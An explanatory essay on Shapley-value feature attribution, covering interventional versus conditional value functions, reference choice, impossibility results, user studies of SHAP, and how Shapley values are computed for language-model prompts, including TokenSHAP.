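The interventional calculation can produce inputs that make no sense, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, warns that credits from such combinations can be misleading when features are highly dependent. The model saw nothing like these inputs in training, and its output for them has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly argues that fixed references and interventional averages overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistical structure.

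Credit for an unused feature can also be useful. If a bank's model excludes ethnicity but uses postcode as a proxy, conditional credits can reveal the connection. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the effect with a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received conditional credit although the model didn't use it. They acknowledge that ordinary correlation analysis can find such proxies too.

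Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose. An applicant who wants to know why a bank's model turned them down needs credits that are "true to the model", while a biologist using a model to find out which genes affect a disease needs credits that are "true to the data". They ran an experiment for each case.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the company LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by credit, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time in that order, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the log-odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features. As the previous section showed, a feature's interventional credit in a linear model is exactly how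 much the output changes when the feature moves from its average value to its actual one. Replacing the features with the largest credits first therefore reverses the largest increases first.

For the second, they used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a regression that tends to select a few features from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional credit found more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional credit, because it gave some credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had left out.

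Interventional credits did about as well when the researchers replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional credits took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the world may therefore do better to change the model than the value function.

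The two camps want to know different things. The interventional version is the natural choice for finding out whether a particular program responds to a particular input, since it gives no credit to an input that the program ignores. The conditional version is better suited to finding out what we can infer about the likely prediction from a feature's value. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) similarly holds that no distribution is better in itself. Practice remains divided. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of Tree SHAP use the interventional one by default.

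### Compared with what?

People who choose the interventional version still have to choose the references. Merrick and Taly prove that an interventional credit is the average of the credits from many games, each of which uses a single reference and explains why the prediction for this applicant differs from the prediction for one other applicant. They recommend choosing references that suit the question. For example, to explain why a student's essay got a B+, one would compare it with essays that got an A−, not with every essay in the class.

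In one example, a model gave a high-income borrower a 28 per cent risk of default, high enough for rejection. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of about zero. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, their attributions were 2, 2 and 3 percentage points. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons, but from the first alone, the other three features would have seemed hardly to matter.

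An unsuitable set of references can dominate the result. Merrick and Taly also explained a prediction about whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, using references in which every possible value of a feature was equally likely. Nearly all the credit went to capital gains. More than 90 per cent of people in the data, including this person, had no capital gains, but almost every artificial reference had some.

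Averaging over references can also hide large effects. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day received an average credit of only 3 rentals for a prediction of 210. Yet in over 60 per cent of the single-reference games, it had the largest credit of any feature in absolute value. Its credits were positive against some references and negative against others, so they mostly cancelled out in the average.

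A single well-chosen reference avoids the cancelling. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected applicant might want a reference of the same age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. They prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies a somewhat longer list of properties than Shapley's. One of these properties is that changing units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the credits. This restores uniqueness once someone has picked a reference, but the theorem doesn't show which reference to pick.

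### The price of conditional values

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice between the two value functions as a catch-22. The conditional version requires a separate distribution of the absent features for every coalition, and in practice researchers have to estimate these with another model of the data.

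The other difficulty is deciding which features count as players. In the earlier game, A earns 4 alone, B earns 2 alone, and together they earn 10. Player C added nothing, so we can leave C out, and the credits are 6 for A and 4 for B. Now suppose that A and B are features and that the dataset also contains D, a perfect copy of B. Under the conditional value function, knowing D is as good as knowing B, and knowing both is no better than knowing one. So D is worth 2 alone, B and D together are worth 2, and A with either or both is worth 10.

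| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| A, D, B | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, D | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| B, D, A | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| D, A, B | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| D, B, A | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 6.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The copy leaves the predictions unchanged, but it raises A's credit from 6 to 6.67 and lowers the combined credit of B and D to 3.33, from the 4 that B had by itself. A gains because it adds more when B's information is already present, and with two sources of that information, this happens in four of the six orders instead of three.

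Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a protected characteristic and D is a harmless-looking feature that matches it perfectly, an auditor who includes both will get different credits from one who includes only B. The credits also don't show which features can be dropped. B's credit is 1.67, even though B adds nothing once A and D are known. *MinShap* (2026) gives this as a reason not to select features by their Shapley values.

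### The price of interventional values

Calculating interventional credits requires the original model's outputs for combinations of feature values that may never occur, though it doesn't require a model of how features depend on one another. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. If the calculation fixes the first two and draws the third from elsewhere in the data, the third will almost certainly not equal their product. Nothing in the model's training ensures a sensible output for such an input.

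In the example with two identical features, the model f = x₁ has interventional credits of 1 and 0. The model f = x₂ makes the same prediction for every input in the data, but its interventional credits are 0 and 1. The model f = 11x₁ − 10x₂ also makes the same predictions, and its interventional credits are 11 and −10. The three models differ only when x₁ and x₂ are unequal, which never happens in the data. All three have conditional credits of 0.5 and 0.5.

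A defender of the interventional version can reply that 11 and −10 accurately describe the third program, and that they would matter if x₁ and x₂ ever differed. That is a good reason to want them when testing software, but a weaker one when explaining a decision about a real applicant. Developers can also exploit the unfamiliar inputs to build models that discriminate against real people but whose explanations look harmless.

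### Modelling the dependence

Some researchers keep the conditional version and try to estimate it better. They have modelled the features with normal distributions, with more flexible distributions built from normal ones, and with neural networks that learn to fill in missing values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses large networks pre-trained to make predictions from tables.

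All these methods assume that the second model describes the data well, even for rare combinations of features. An error in that model changes the credits even if the model under study stays the same. Users also can't easily tell how large the error is. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, two leading software packages provide no confidence intervals with established reliability for conditional importances.

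### Adding causal knowledge

Other repairs use information about which features cause which. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the symmetry axiom and averages only over orders that agree with this information, usually those in which causes join before their effects. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a user who doesn't know the whole causal structure can put a single known cause first and give equal weight to every order of the remaining features.

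In the game with the copy, suppose B causes D. If B must join before D, D always adds nothing and gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues say that the credits of A and B then return to what they were without the copy, which is correct if D must join after both A and B. If the only rule is that B precedes D, three orders remain (A, B, D; B, A, D; and B, D, A), and with equal weights they still give 6.67 to A and 3.33 to B. The result therefore depends on how the user weights the allowed orders, as well as on the causal claim.

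*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the feature orders but changes the value function. It intervenes on the features in the world, whereas Janzing and colleagues intervene only on the model's inputs. Setting a feature to its value can therefore change other features that depend on it, and the credit includes these indirect effects. For the model f = x₁ with two identical features, the two methods give the following credits.

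| Why x₁ and x₂ are equal | Asymmetric credits (with conditional worths) | Causal credits |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Something else causes both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

The rows use the same data and model and differ only in the assumed cause. Because the two features are equal in all three cases, one cannot tell from the data which assumption is right and needs outside knowledge to choose. Kumar and colleagues regard the sensitivity of asymmetric values to such prior knowledge as a significant limitation.

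*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that putting causes first deprives a cause of credit for working together with its effects. If A caused B in the original game, A would always join first and get 4, never the 8 it adds when B is already there. The paper instead treats the links in a causal diagram of the features as the players, so that a feature's direct effect on the output can join separately from its effect through another feature. This requires a complete causal diagram without loops, a much stronger assumption than a partial order.

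### Reporting the choice

The easiest remedy is to publish the choices along with the credits. Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist in 2026, under which researchers should state, among other things, what counts as a feature, which reference or references they used, and which value function. For tabular data, the survey recommends interventional Tree SHAP as the default, with a discussion of the conditional version where features are structurally connected, such as when one column is calculated from another.

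A checklist needs no causal diagram or second model of the data, but it assumes that readers can work out what the stated choices imply. In the two-feature example, a reader who knows that the credits of 0.5 and 0.5 are conditional can tell that they don't show that the model uses x₂. Without that information, the same numbers look like evidence that the model relies on both features equally.

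## What can be concluded from a feature's Shapley value?

Readers who know how a calculation filled in the absent features still have to interpret the credits. People usually take a large credit to mean that the feature matters a lot, a positive credit to mean that raising the feature's value would raise the output, and a credit of zero to mean that the model ignores the feature.

These readings come from linear models, where they are nearly right. With independent features, the credit in a linear model is wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the weight times the distance from the average. Dividing the credit by that distance gives the weight, which gives the effect of any change. The credit alone shows neither the direction nor the size of that effect. The loan applicant in the earlier example got +10 points for a below-average income, but raising that income would lower the predicted risk. An applicant with exactly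 average income would get zero credit for it, even though the same model relies heavily on income.

Something similar holds for additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. If the features are independent, a feature's credit is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. Plotting many applicants' credits against their values therefore traces the curve and shows where the output rises and falls. It is harder to draw conclusions when features interact, or when only the credits for a single input are available.

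### Large credits

Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features together. Suppose it has two independent features, both with an average of zero, and their values for a given input are 0.1 and 100, so the output is 10. If either feature is absent, the average output is zero, so each feature contributes nothing when it is added first and 10 when it is added second. Each feature's Shapley value is the average of these, 5. Yet increasing the first feature by 1 would raise the output from 10 to 110, while increasing the second by 1 would raise it only to 10.1. With d such features, each has a Shapley value of f(x)/d, whatever its own value.

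The equal split reflects that neither feature is more indispensable than the other, since replacing either with its average removes the whole output. It doesn't help someone decide which feature to change.

Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the additivity axiom. They cite the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called it "mathematically convenient". Without it, other rules are possible, such as giving dummy players nothing and dividing the total equally among everyone else. In the bank's linear model, that rule would give equal credit to income, debts and years in the job, so the applicant would learn almost nothing. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for a model that multiplies its features as the equal split is for one that adds them.

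Young's theorem derives the Shapley formula without assuming additivity. This is a good argument for using the formula to divide a total, but it doesn't show that a feature's share indicates what would happen if the feature changed.

### Which way to move a feature

Kumar and colleagues' other example has a single feature and the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². The feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2 and gets a credit of 2. Raising this person's x would lower the score, which peaks at x = 1 and falls to 1 at x = 2. Yet even the correction that works for linear models suggests that a higher x would raise the score, because the credit is positive and the person's value is above average.

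The problem remains even when the person is compared with someone who has the desired outcome, as Merrick and Taly's approach allows. When there are several features, a feature's Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, and the effect of changing only that feature to the other person's value is just one of them.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such failures are possible for a very wide range of models and methods. The reason is easiest to see with one feature, a reference of 0 and an input of 1. Here are two models:

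| Feature value | f(x) = x | f(x) = 4x − 3x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.17 |
| 1 (input) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.77 |

Efficiency requires the feature's credit to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, so the credit is 1 for both models. At the input, however, the first model's output is rising and the second's is falling. The credit therefore doesn't show whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output.

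Bilodeau and colleagues treat the problem as a statistical test. Someone sees the attribution for one input and has to choose between two hypotheses about how the model responds when a feature moves a short distance from its current value, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The test's specificity is the probability of choosing the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when that is true. Both figures are for the models on which the test does worst. A perfect test scores 1 on both, while tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both. They prove that any test based on a complete and linear attribution method satisfies

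specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The two figures can therefore never add up to more than 1, which guessing also achieves.

"Complete" is another word for efficient. "Linear" means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. The interventional version of SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference to the input. (Conditional SHAP can lose linearity when features are dependent, because one feature's function then affects another's credit.)

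The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the references lie outside the range of changes under study. A single training example outside that range is enough. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes models that combine any behaviour of interest near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

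Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by showing that a feature can receive any credit, however the model behaves near the input. They keep the model fixed near the input and change it further away, where some of the references lie, until the credit reaches the desired value. Doing this for one model that rises near the input and another that falls there gives two models with the same credit.

The theorem is about what someone can infer from one attribution. Credits for inputs at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 would distinguish the two models in the table, but only because computing them means running the model at those values.

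### How trained models behave

A defender of SHAP can also reply that the theorem is about the worst models in a class, which training may never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't rule this out, so they also looked at how often the credits mislead on average.

They first considered random models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is 1. They state that the credit and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time when xⁿ averages between ½ and 1 over the references. For instance, if n is 2 and the references are −0.8 and 0.8, the credit is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31 per cent of the time. The result needs a further condition that they don't state, such as that the references average zero. If n is still 2 but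 the only reference is 0.75, the signs differ only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and examined 20 test inputs per network. Five of the datasets were tables of data on wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and abalone (a kind of sea snail), and three were collections of images. To measure how a network actually responded to a feature, they changed that feature by up to a tenth of its range in each direction. They checked whether the attributions could answer two questions. The first was whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it would. The second was whether the output was more sensitive to that feature than to 80 per cent of features.

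SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every case. The networks were accurate, with averages of 80 to 100 per cent on the seven classification datasets. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as its slope, did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did on the images.

The poor results on direction may be partly due to how the researchers interpreted the credits. Their test predicts that the output rises as a feature increases whenever the feature's credit exceeds some threshold, whether the feature is above or below its average. This rule would fail even for a linear model, as in the example of the loan applicant's income. It may also help explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its average. No value lies below the minimum,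 so with that reference, the credit in a linear model has the same sign as the weight. But Bilodeau and colleagues say that their test follows published uses of these methods. The theorem also covers every way of interpreting an attribution, including ones that correct for the average.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For example, one can check whether a higher income would lower an applicant's predicted risk by entering a higher income and comparing the predictions.

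They also calculate how many runs are enough to detect whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray, assuming a known limit on how steeply the output can change. Suppose the watermark covers ten pixels and we want to know whether changing them by 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs with randomly altered pixels would detect such a response over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. For a single feature, the same formula gives five runs. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

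Direct testing therefore takes little work when the question is narrow and a lot when it is broad. It also requires a question to test. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values might help guide an investigation, but doubt that they directly answer any specific question about errors or bias in a model.

### Credits of zero

Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example of how researchers interpret Shapley values close to zero. In a 2021 *Nature* study of cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to assess the trials' eligibility rules. They concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on a trial's estimate of how much a treatment improved survival.

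A trial either applies such a rule or drops it, so the rule is a feature with only two values. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof is for continuous features, and they say it extends to features with more than a few values. It therefore doesn't directly cover two-valued features, such as whether a prompt contains a given word. But a two-valued feature can also get a credit of zero while affecting the output, because its positive marginal contributions in some coalitions can cancel its negative ones in others.

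*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with three features, each either 0 or 1. The output equals the second feature if the first is 1, and the third feature if the first is 0. Every combination of values is equally likely, and the worth of a coalition of features is the average output when its members have their actual values.

Suppose that all three features are 1, so the output is 1. The average output over all combinations is 1/2. If the switch joins first, the average stays at 1/2, because the model now copies the second feature, which is still unknown. If the switch joins after only the second feature, the average rises from 3/4 to 1, because the model now copies a known 1. If it joins after only the third feature, the average falls from 3/4 to 1/2, because the model now ignores the third feature. If it joins last, the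 average is already 1 and doesn't change. The increase and decrease of 1/4 have equal weight, so they cancel and the switch's Shapley value is zero.

Zero credit is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a feature. However, the interventional value function gives no credit to a feature that the model ignores, so an exact nonzero credit from it shows that the model responds to the feature for at least some combination of inputs. Those combinations may be very different from the input being explained.

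### Credit for an irrelevant feature

Huang and Marques-Silva's main criticism rests on a logical definition of relevance. They call a set of features sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

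When all three features in the example are 1, there are two minimal sufficient sets. One contains the switch and the second feature. The other contains the second and third features, which guarantee an output of 1 whatever the switch's value. Each feature is in at least one of these sets, so all three are relevant, even though the switch has a Shapley value of zero.

Now suppose that the second feature is 0 while the switch and the third feature are still 1, so the output is 0. The only minimal sufficient set consists of the switch and the second feature, so the third feature is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is as follows.

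| Features already present | Average output before the third joins | Average output after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 3/4 | +1/4 | 1/3 |
| Switch | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 | 1/6 |
| Switch and second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The third feature's credit is (1/3 × 1/4) + (1/6 × 1/4) = 1/8, all of it from coalitions in which the position of the switch is unknown.

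*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of features above a minimum of two or three. In some, an irrelevant feature gets more credit than a relevant one.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, find the same problem in models with continuous features. In their example, the sign of one feature determines whether the model applies a linear formula to features 1 and 2 or to features 3 and 4. When the model uses features 1 and 2, features 3 and 4 can still get credit, in proportion to the probability of the opposite sign. This happens even when the features are independent and the Shapley values are calculated exactly. Many neural networks also apply different linear formulas in different regions of the input space, so Amoukou and Brunel expect these networks' Shapley values to mix in information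 from regions that don't contain the input.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. The credit of 1/8 is part of the explanation of why the output is 0 when the average is 1/2, and a third feature of 1 does raise the expected output for someone who doesn't know the switch's position. The third feature also matters to what would happen if the switch were flipped. The output would change from 0 to 1, but only because the third feature is 1. Huang and Marques-Silva's definition is stricter and covers only what is needed to guarantee the prediction. Someone who reads a SHAP plot as a list of the reasons for a decision probably expects something closer to their definition.

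### Is the fault in the Shapley value or the value function?

The titles of the 2023 papers attribute the problem to Shapley values. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a survey by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva published in April 2026, attributes it to the value function instead. The survey keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the average output with a value of 1 if a coalition is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. The Shapley values of this game are the "corrected SHAP scores".

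In the switch example, the two value functions give these credits:

| Feature | All three are 1: SHAP | All three are 1: corrected | Second is 0: SHAP | Second is 0: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0 | 1/6 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| Second | 3/8 | 2/3 | −3/8 | 1/2 |
| Third | 1/8 | 1/6 | 1/8 | 0 |

For all models, the corrected score is zero for the irrelevant feature and positive for every relevant one. Contributions can't cancel, because adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient.

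So when irrelevant features get credit, the problem is the value function, or the expectation that a value function based on averages will identify what guarantees a prediction. But Shapley's formula also averages a feature's marginal contributions, so anyone who needs to know what the feature does in one particular combination has to look at the individual contributions.

The corrected scores also have limits. They add up to 1 instead of the difference between the prediction and the average, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to them. But they are never negative and don't indicate which way to move a feature. For a model that outputs a number, the user must decide how large a change in the output counts. Because a guarantee must hold for every possible value of the other features, a single combination that no real applicant would have can make a feature relevant. In a large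 model, nearly everything might be relevant. Létoffé and colleagues reduce this problem for complex models by checking sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, which makes the result depend on the sample.

The examples use yes-or-no features and outputs that jump suddenly, but the same problem can also occur in a model whose features and outputs are continuous and whose output changes only gradually. Létoffé and colleagues construct such a model. At the input they examine, the first feature alone fixes the prediction but gets a SHAP score of zero, while the irrelevant second feature gets all the credit. Because they built the model to demonstrate the problem, it doesn't show how common the problem is in smooth models.

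Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from SHAP with those from nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores, on ten tables of data and a set of handwritten digits. They measured the overlap between the two methods' top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, between 0.05 and about 0.7 for the other tables, and 0 for the digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the iris data but fair for several of the other datasets. One would expect a low overlap from two methods that measure different things, and it doesn't by itself show which ranking is more useful.

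Létoffé and colleagues also quote other researchers who defend SHAP by saying that it has contributed to significant discoveries in science, engineering and business, and that the 2017 paper had over 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour and that the most significant conclusions based on SHAP need to be reassessed. How much a result needs reassessing presumably depends on how SHAP was used. If SHAP suggested a gene to study and a laboratory experiment then confirmed its role, the discovery rests on the experiment. If the SHAP plot is the only evidence, the conclusion is much less secure.

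SHAP's software adds estimation errors to these problems. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its feature rankings with exact ones for 3,200 predictions by small decision trees with yes-or-no features. The software ranked all the features correctly for only 3.5 per cent of the predictions.

### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

Many people use SHAP to rank features for a whole model, usually by the average size of each feature's credit regardless of sign. They may then treat the ranking as a finding about the world, for example that income is the main cause of default. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can have all of the following properties:

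- It is faithful, meaning that it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more credit.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is complete, meaning that it decides the order of every pair. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of credits.)

The proof takes four lines. Suppose that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, and that training can produce one model in which income matters more and another in which the ratio matters more. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking has to put the same one first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the models. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. The argument applies to any method of ranking features, not just SHAP.

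The argument depends mainly on the assumption that training can produce both models. Caraker and colleagues argue that standard training methods inevitably produce both when two features are interchangeable, because only chance decides which feature a model uses more. Two retrained models then disagree about the order of the features half of the time. For one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, the measured rate was 48 per cent. Reversals should be rarer when one feature is clearly more useful than the other, but Caraker and colleagues still found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

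They propose training at least 25 models and averaging each feature's credit across them. This reduces the rate of reversals to below 1 per cent for features that really differ in importance, and leaves interchangeable features roughly tied. The average describes what models of this kind tend to learn from the data, so it may not match the model a bank uses to make decisions.

Caraker and colleagues say their result is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. If two models use correlated features differently, their rankings ought to differ. A bank can therefore use a ranking to describe its current model, but not to infer that income matters more than the debt ratio in general, or that the two will rank in the same order in next month's version of the model.

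### What people conclude in practice

People who use SHAP are often unaware of these restrictions. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists who used tools including the SHAP software. Many participants misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

Kumar and colleagues worry that people will accept an explanation because it fits what they already believe. They cite Samir Passi and Steven Jackson's 2018 observations of a corporate data science team. Managers there judged a model useful as soon as they saw that some of its most important features matched their intuitions about the business. When other features didn't match, a data scientist reminded the managers that models don't process data as people do and can reveal things people may not know.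 Because a match counted in the model's favor and a mismatch could be explained as a discovery, no list of features could count against the model.

Shapley values may also differ from the explanations that people give each other. Kumar and colleagues draw on social science research finding that people usually explain why one thing happened instead of another. SHAP usually compares a prediction with the average prediction, which may not match the prediction for any actual person.

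People are also selective about causes. Kumar and colleagues borrow the example of a beetle species that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people tend to cite the temperature, because the wings wouldn't have grown long without it, whereas one mutation would have been enough. Kumar and colleagues see this preference as incompatible with dividing the credit among all three causes. The conflict may be smaller than they suggest, because the temperature also has the largest Shapley value. If a combination of causes is worth 1 when it produces long wings and 0 otherwise, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6.

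Lundberg and Lee's experiments with two small games also support that more favourable view, but the experiments didn't test whether SHAP helps people understand a model. According to Kumar and colleagues, Hilde Weerts and colleagues tested in 2019 whether SHAP helped people judge if a prediction was correct, and found no evidence that it did.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in a larger test, reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They asked 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, to decide whether cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health were risky. Participants saw either no explanation or one based on one of eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they filled in absent features. Each participant saw a random mix of these conditions, and the screen layout was otherwise the same. The study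 collected 3,735 case reviews.

None of the eight versions reliably made decisions more accurate, but several made participants more confident. Compared with no explanation, the odds of reporting greater confidence were 58 per cent higher with conditional Shapley values, 55 per cent higher with references chosen to produce a different prediction, and 49 per cent higher with average values as the reference. For about half of the versions, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance, although Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write in their summary that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence". They warn that confidence without greater accuracy could lead analysts to rely too much on the model.

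The study also casts doubt on the usual ways of testing explanations without people. Researchers often assume, for example, that an explanation is easier to use if it concentrates the credit on a few features. In this study, such explanations were associated with lower confidence, and none of the standard measures predicted well how clear participants found an explanation.

The accuracy estimates are imprecise. With the best-performing version, the odds of a correct decision were 19 per cent higher than with no explanation, but the margin of error runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study could have missed a real benefit. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that results may differ for images and language.

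## How are Shapley values computed for a language model's prompt?

Before computing Shapley values for a prompt, a researcher has to decide which pieces of text are the players, what input the model receives when a piece is absent, and which number measures the model's answer. The pieces have to be chosen because a prompt doesn't come already divided into features, as a row in a table of loan applicants does.

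### Turning a prompt into a game

The players can be tokens, words, sentences or the fields of a structured prompt, such as a customer's age and income. Researchers have also used edits to a prompt and steps in a model's reasoning text as players. Smaller players give more detail but form many more coalitions. A prompt of 300 words in 15 sentences has 2³⁰⁰ coalitions of words but only 32,768 coalitions of sentences. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) chose sentences because a sentence expresses a complete thought, while a token by itself is ambiguous.

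To make a player absent, one can delete it, mask it or replace it. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Deleting "never" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Masking it puts a placeholder where the word was, which indicates that something is missing. Some models were trained with such placeholders, but most chatbots weren't, so it is unclear what a chatbot's response to one means. Replacing "never" with "rarely" keeps most of the meaning. The credit for "never" therefore depends on whether it is deleted, masked or replaced, and on which word replaces it.

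*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages over all possible replacements for a token instead of choosing one. The method keeps the token's position and considers every token in the vocabulary that could fill it, weighted by the probability the model gives it given the rest of the prompt. A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability with the actual token and the response's average probability over all the tokens that could fill the position. If the response has a probability of 0.02 with the actual token and 0.005 on average, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. The score measures one token at a time and isn't a Shapley value, but the method fills in the absent token as a conditional value function would. As with that function, a token that the rest of the prompt makes almost certain gets a score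 near zero, even if the model relies on it.

The payoff can be the probability of one answer, the log-odds between two answers, the log-probability of a whole response, or the similarity between the new response and the original one. An example in *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. A language model was used to assign an industry to a one-line description of the lender Upstart: "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace." The players are "AI" and "lending", and an absent word is deleted. The first two columns of numbers below are the model's probabilities for two industries, and the third is the log-odds calculated from them.

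| | Technology | Finance | Log-odds of technology against finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word present | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| "AI" only | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.31 |
| "lending" only | 0.05 | 0.82 | −2.80 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Shapley value of "AI" | 0.545 | −0.31 | 3.11 |
| Shapley value of "lending" | −0.225 | 0.48 | −2.99 |

Every column uses the same prompt and model but explains a different output. For the likelihood of technology, "AI" has more than twice as much influence as "lending". For the likelihood of finance, "lending" has more influence and both signs are reversed. For the likelihood of technology relative to finance, the two words have opposite effects of almost equal size. The result also depends on the choice of players. If "AI lending" is a single player, it gets a credit of 0.32 for technology, and the explanation no longer shows the opposing effects of the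 two words.

### TokenSHAP

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, offer a method that needs only the text of a model's responses, so it also works for models whose probabilities are hidden. It has five steps:

1. Split the prompt into n tokens or longer pieces, and record the model's response to the full prompt.
2. Make n shortened prompts, each with one piece deleted. Add a random sample of the other combinations of pieces.
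3. Run the model on each shortened prompt and compare its response with the original one. The comparison counts the words in both responses, giving rarer words more weight, and produces a similarity between 0 (no words in common) and 1 (the same words in the same proportions).
4. For each piece, take the average similarity over the combinations that include it and subtract the average over those that don't.
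5. Rescale the results so that users can compare them across prompts and models.

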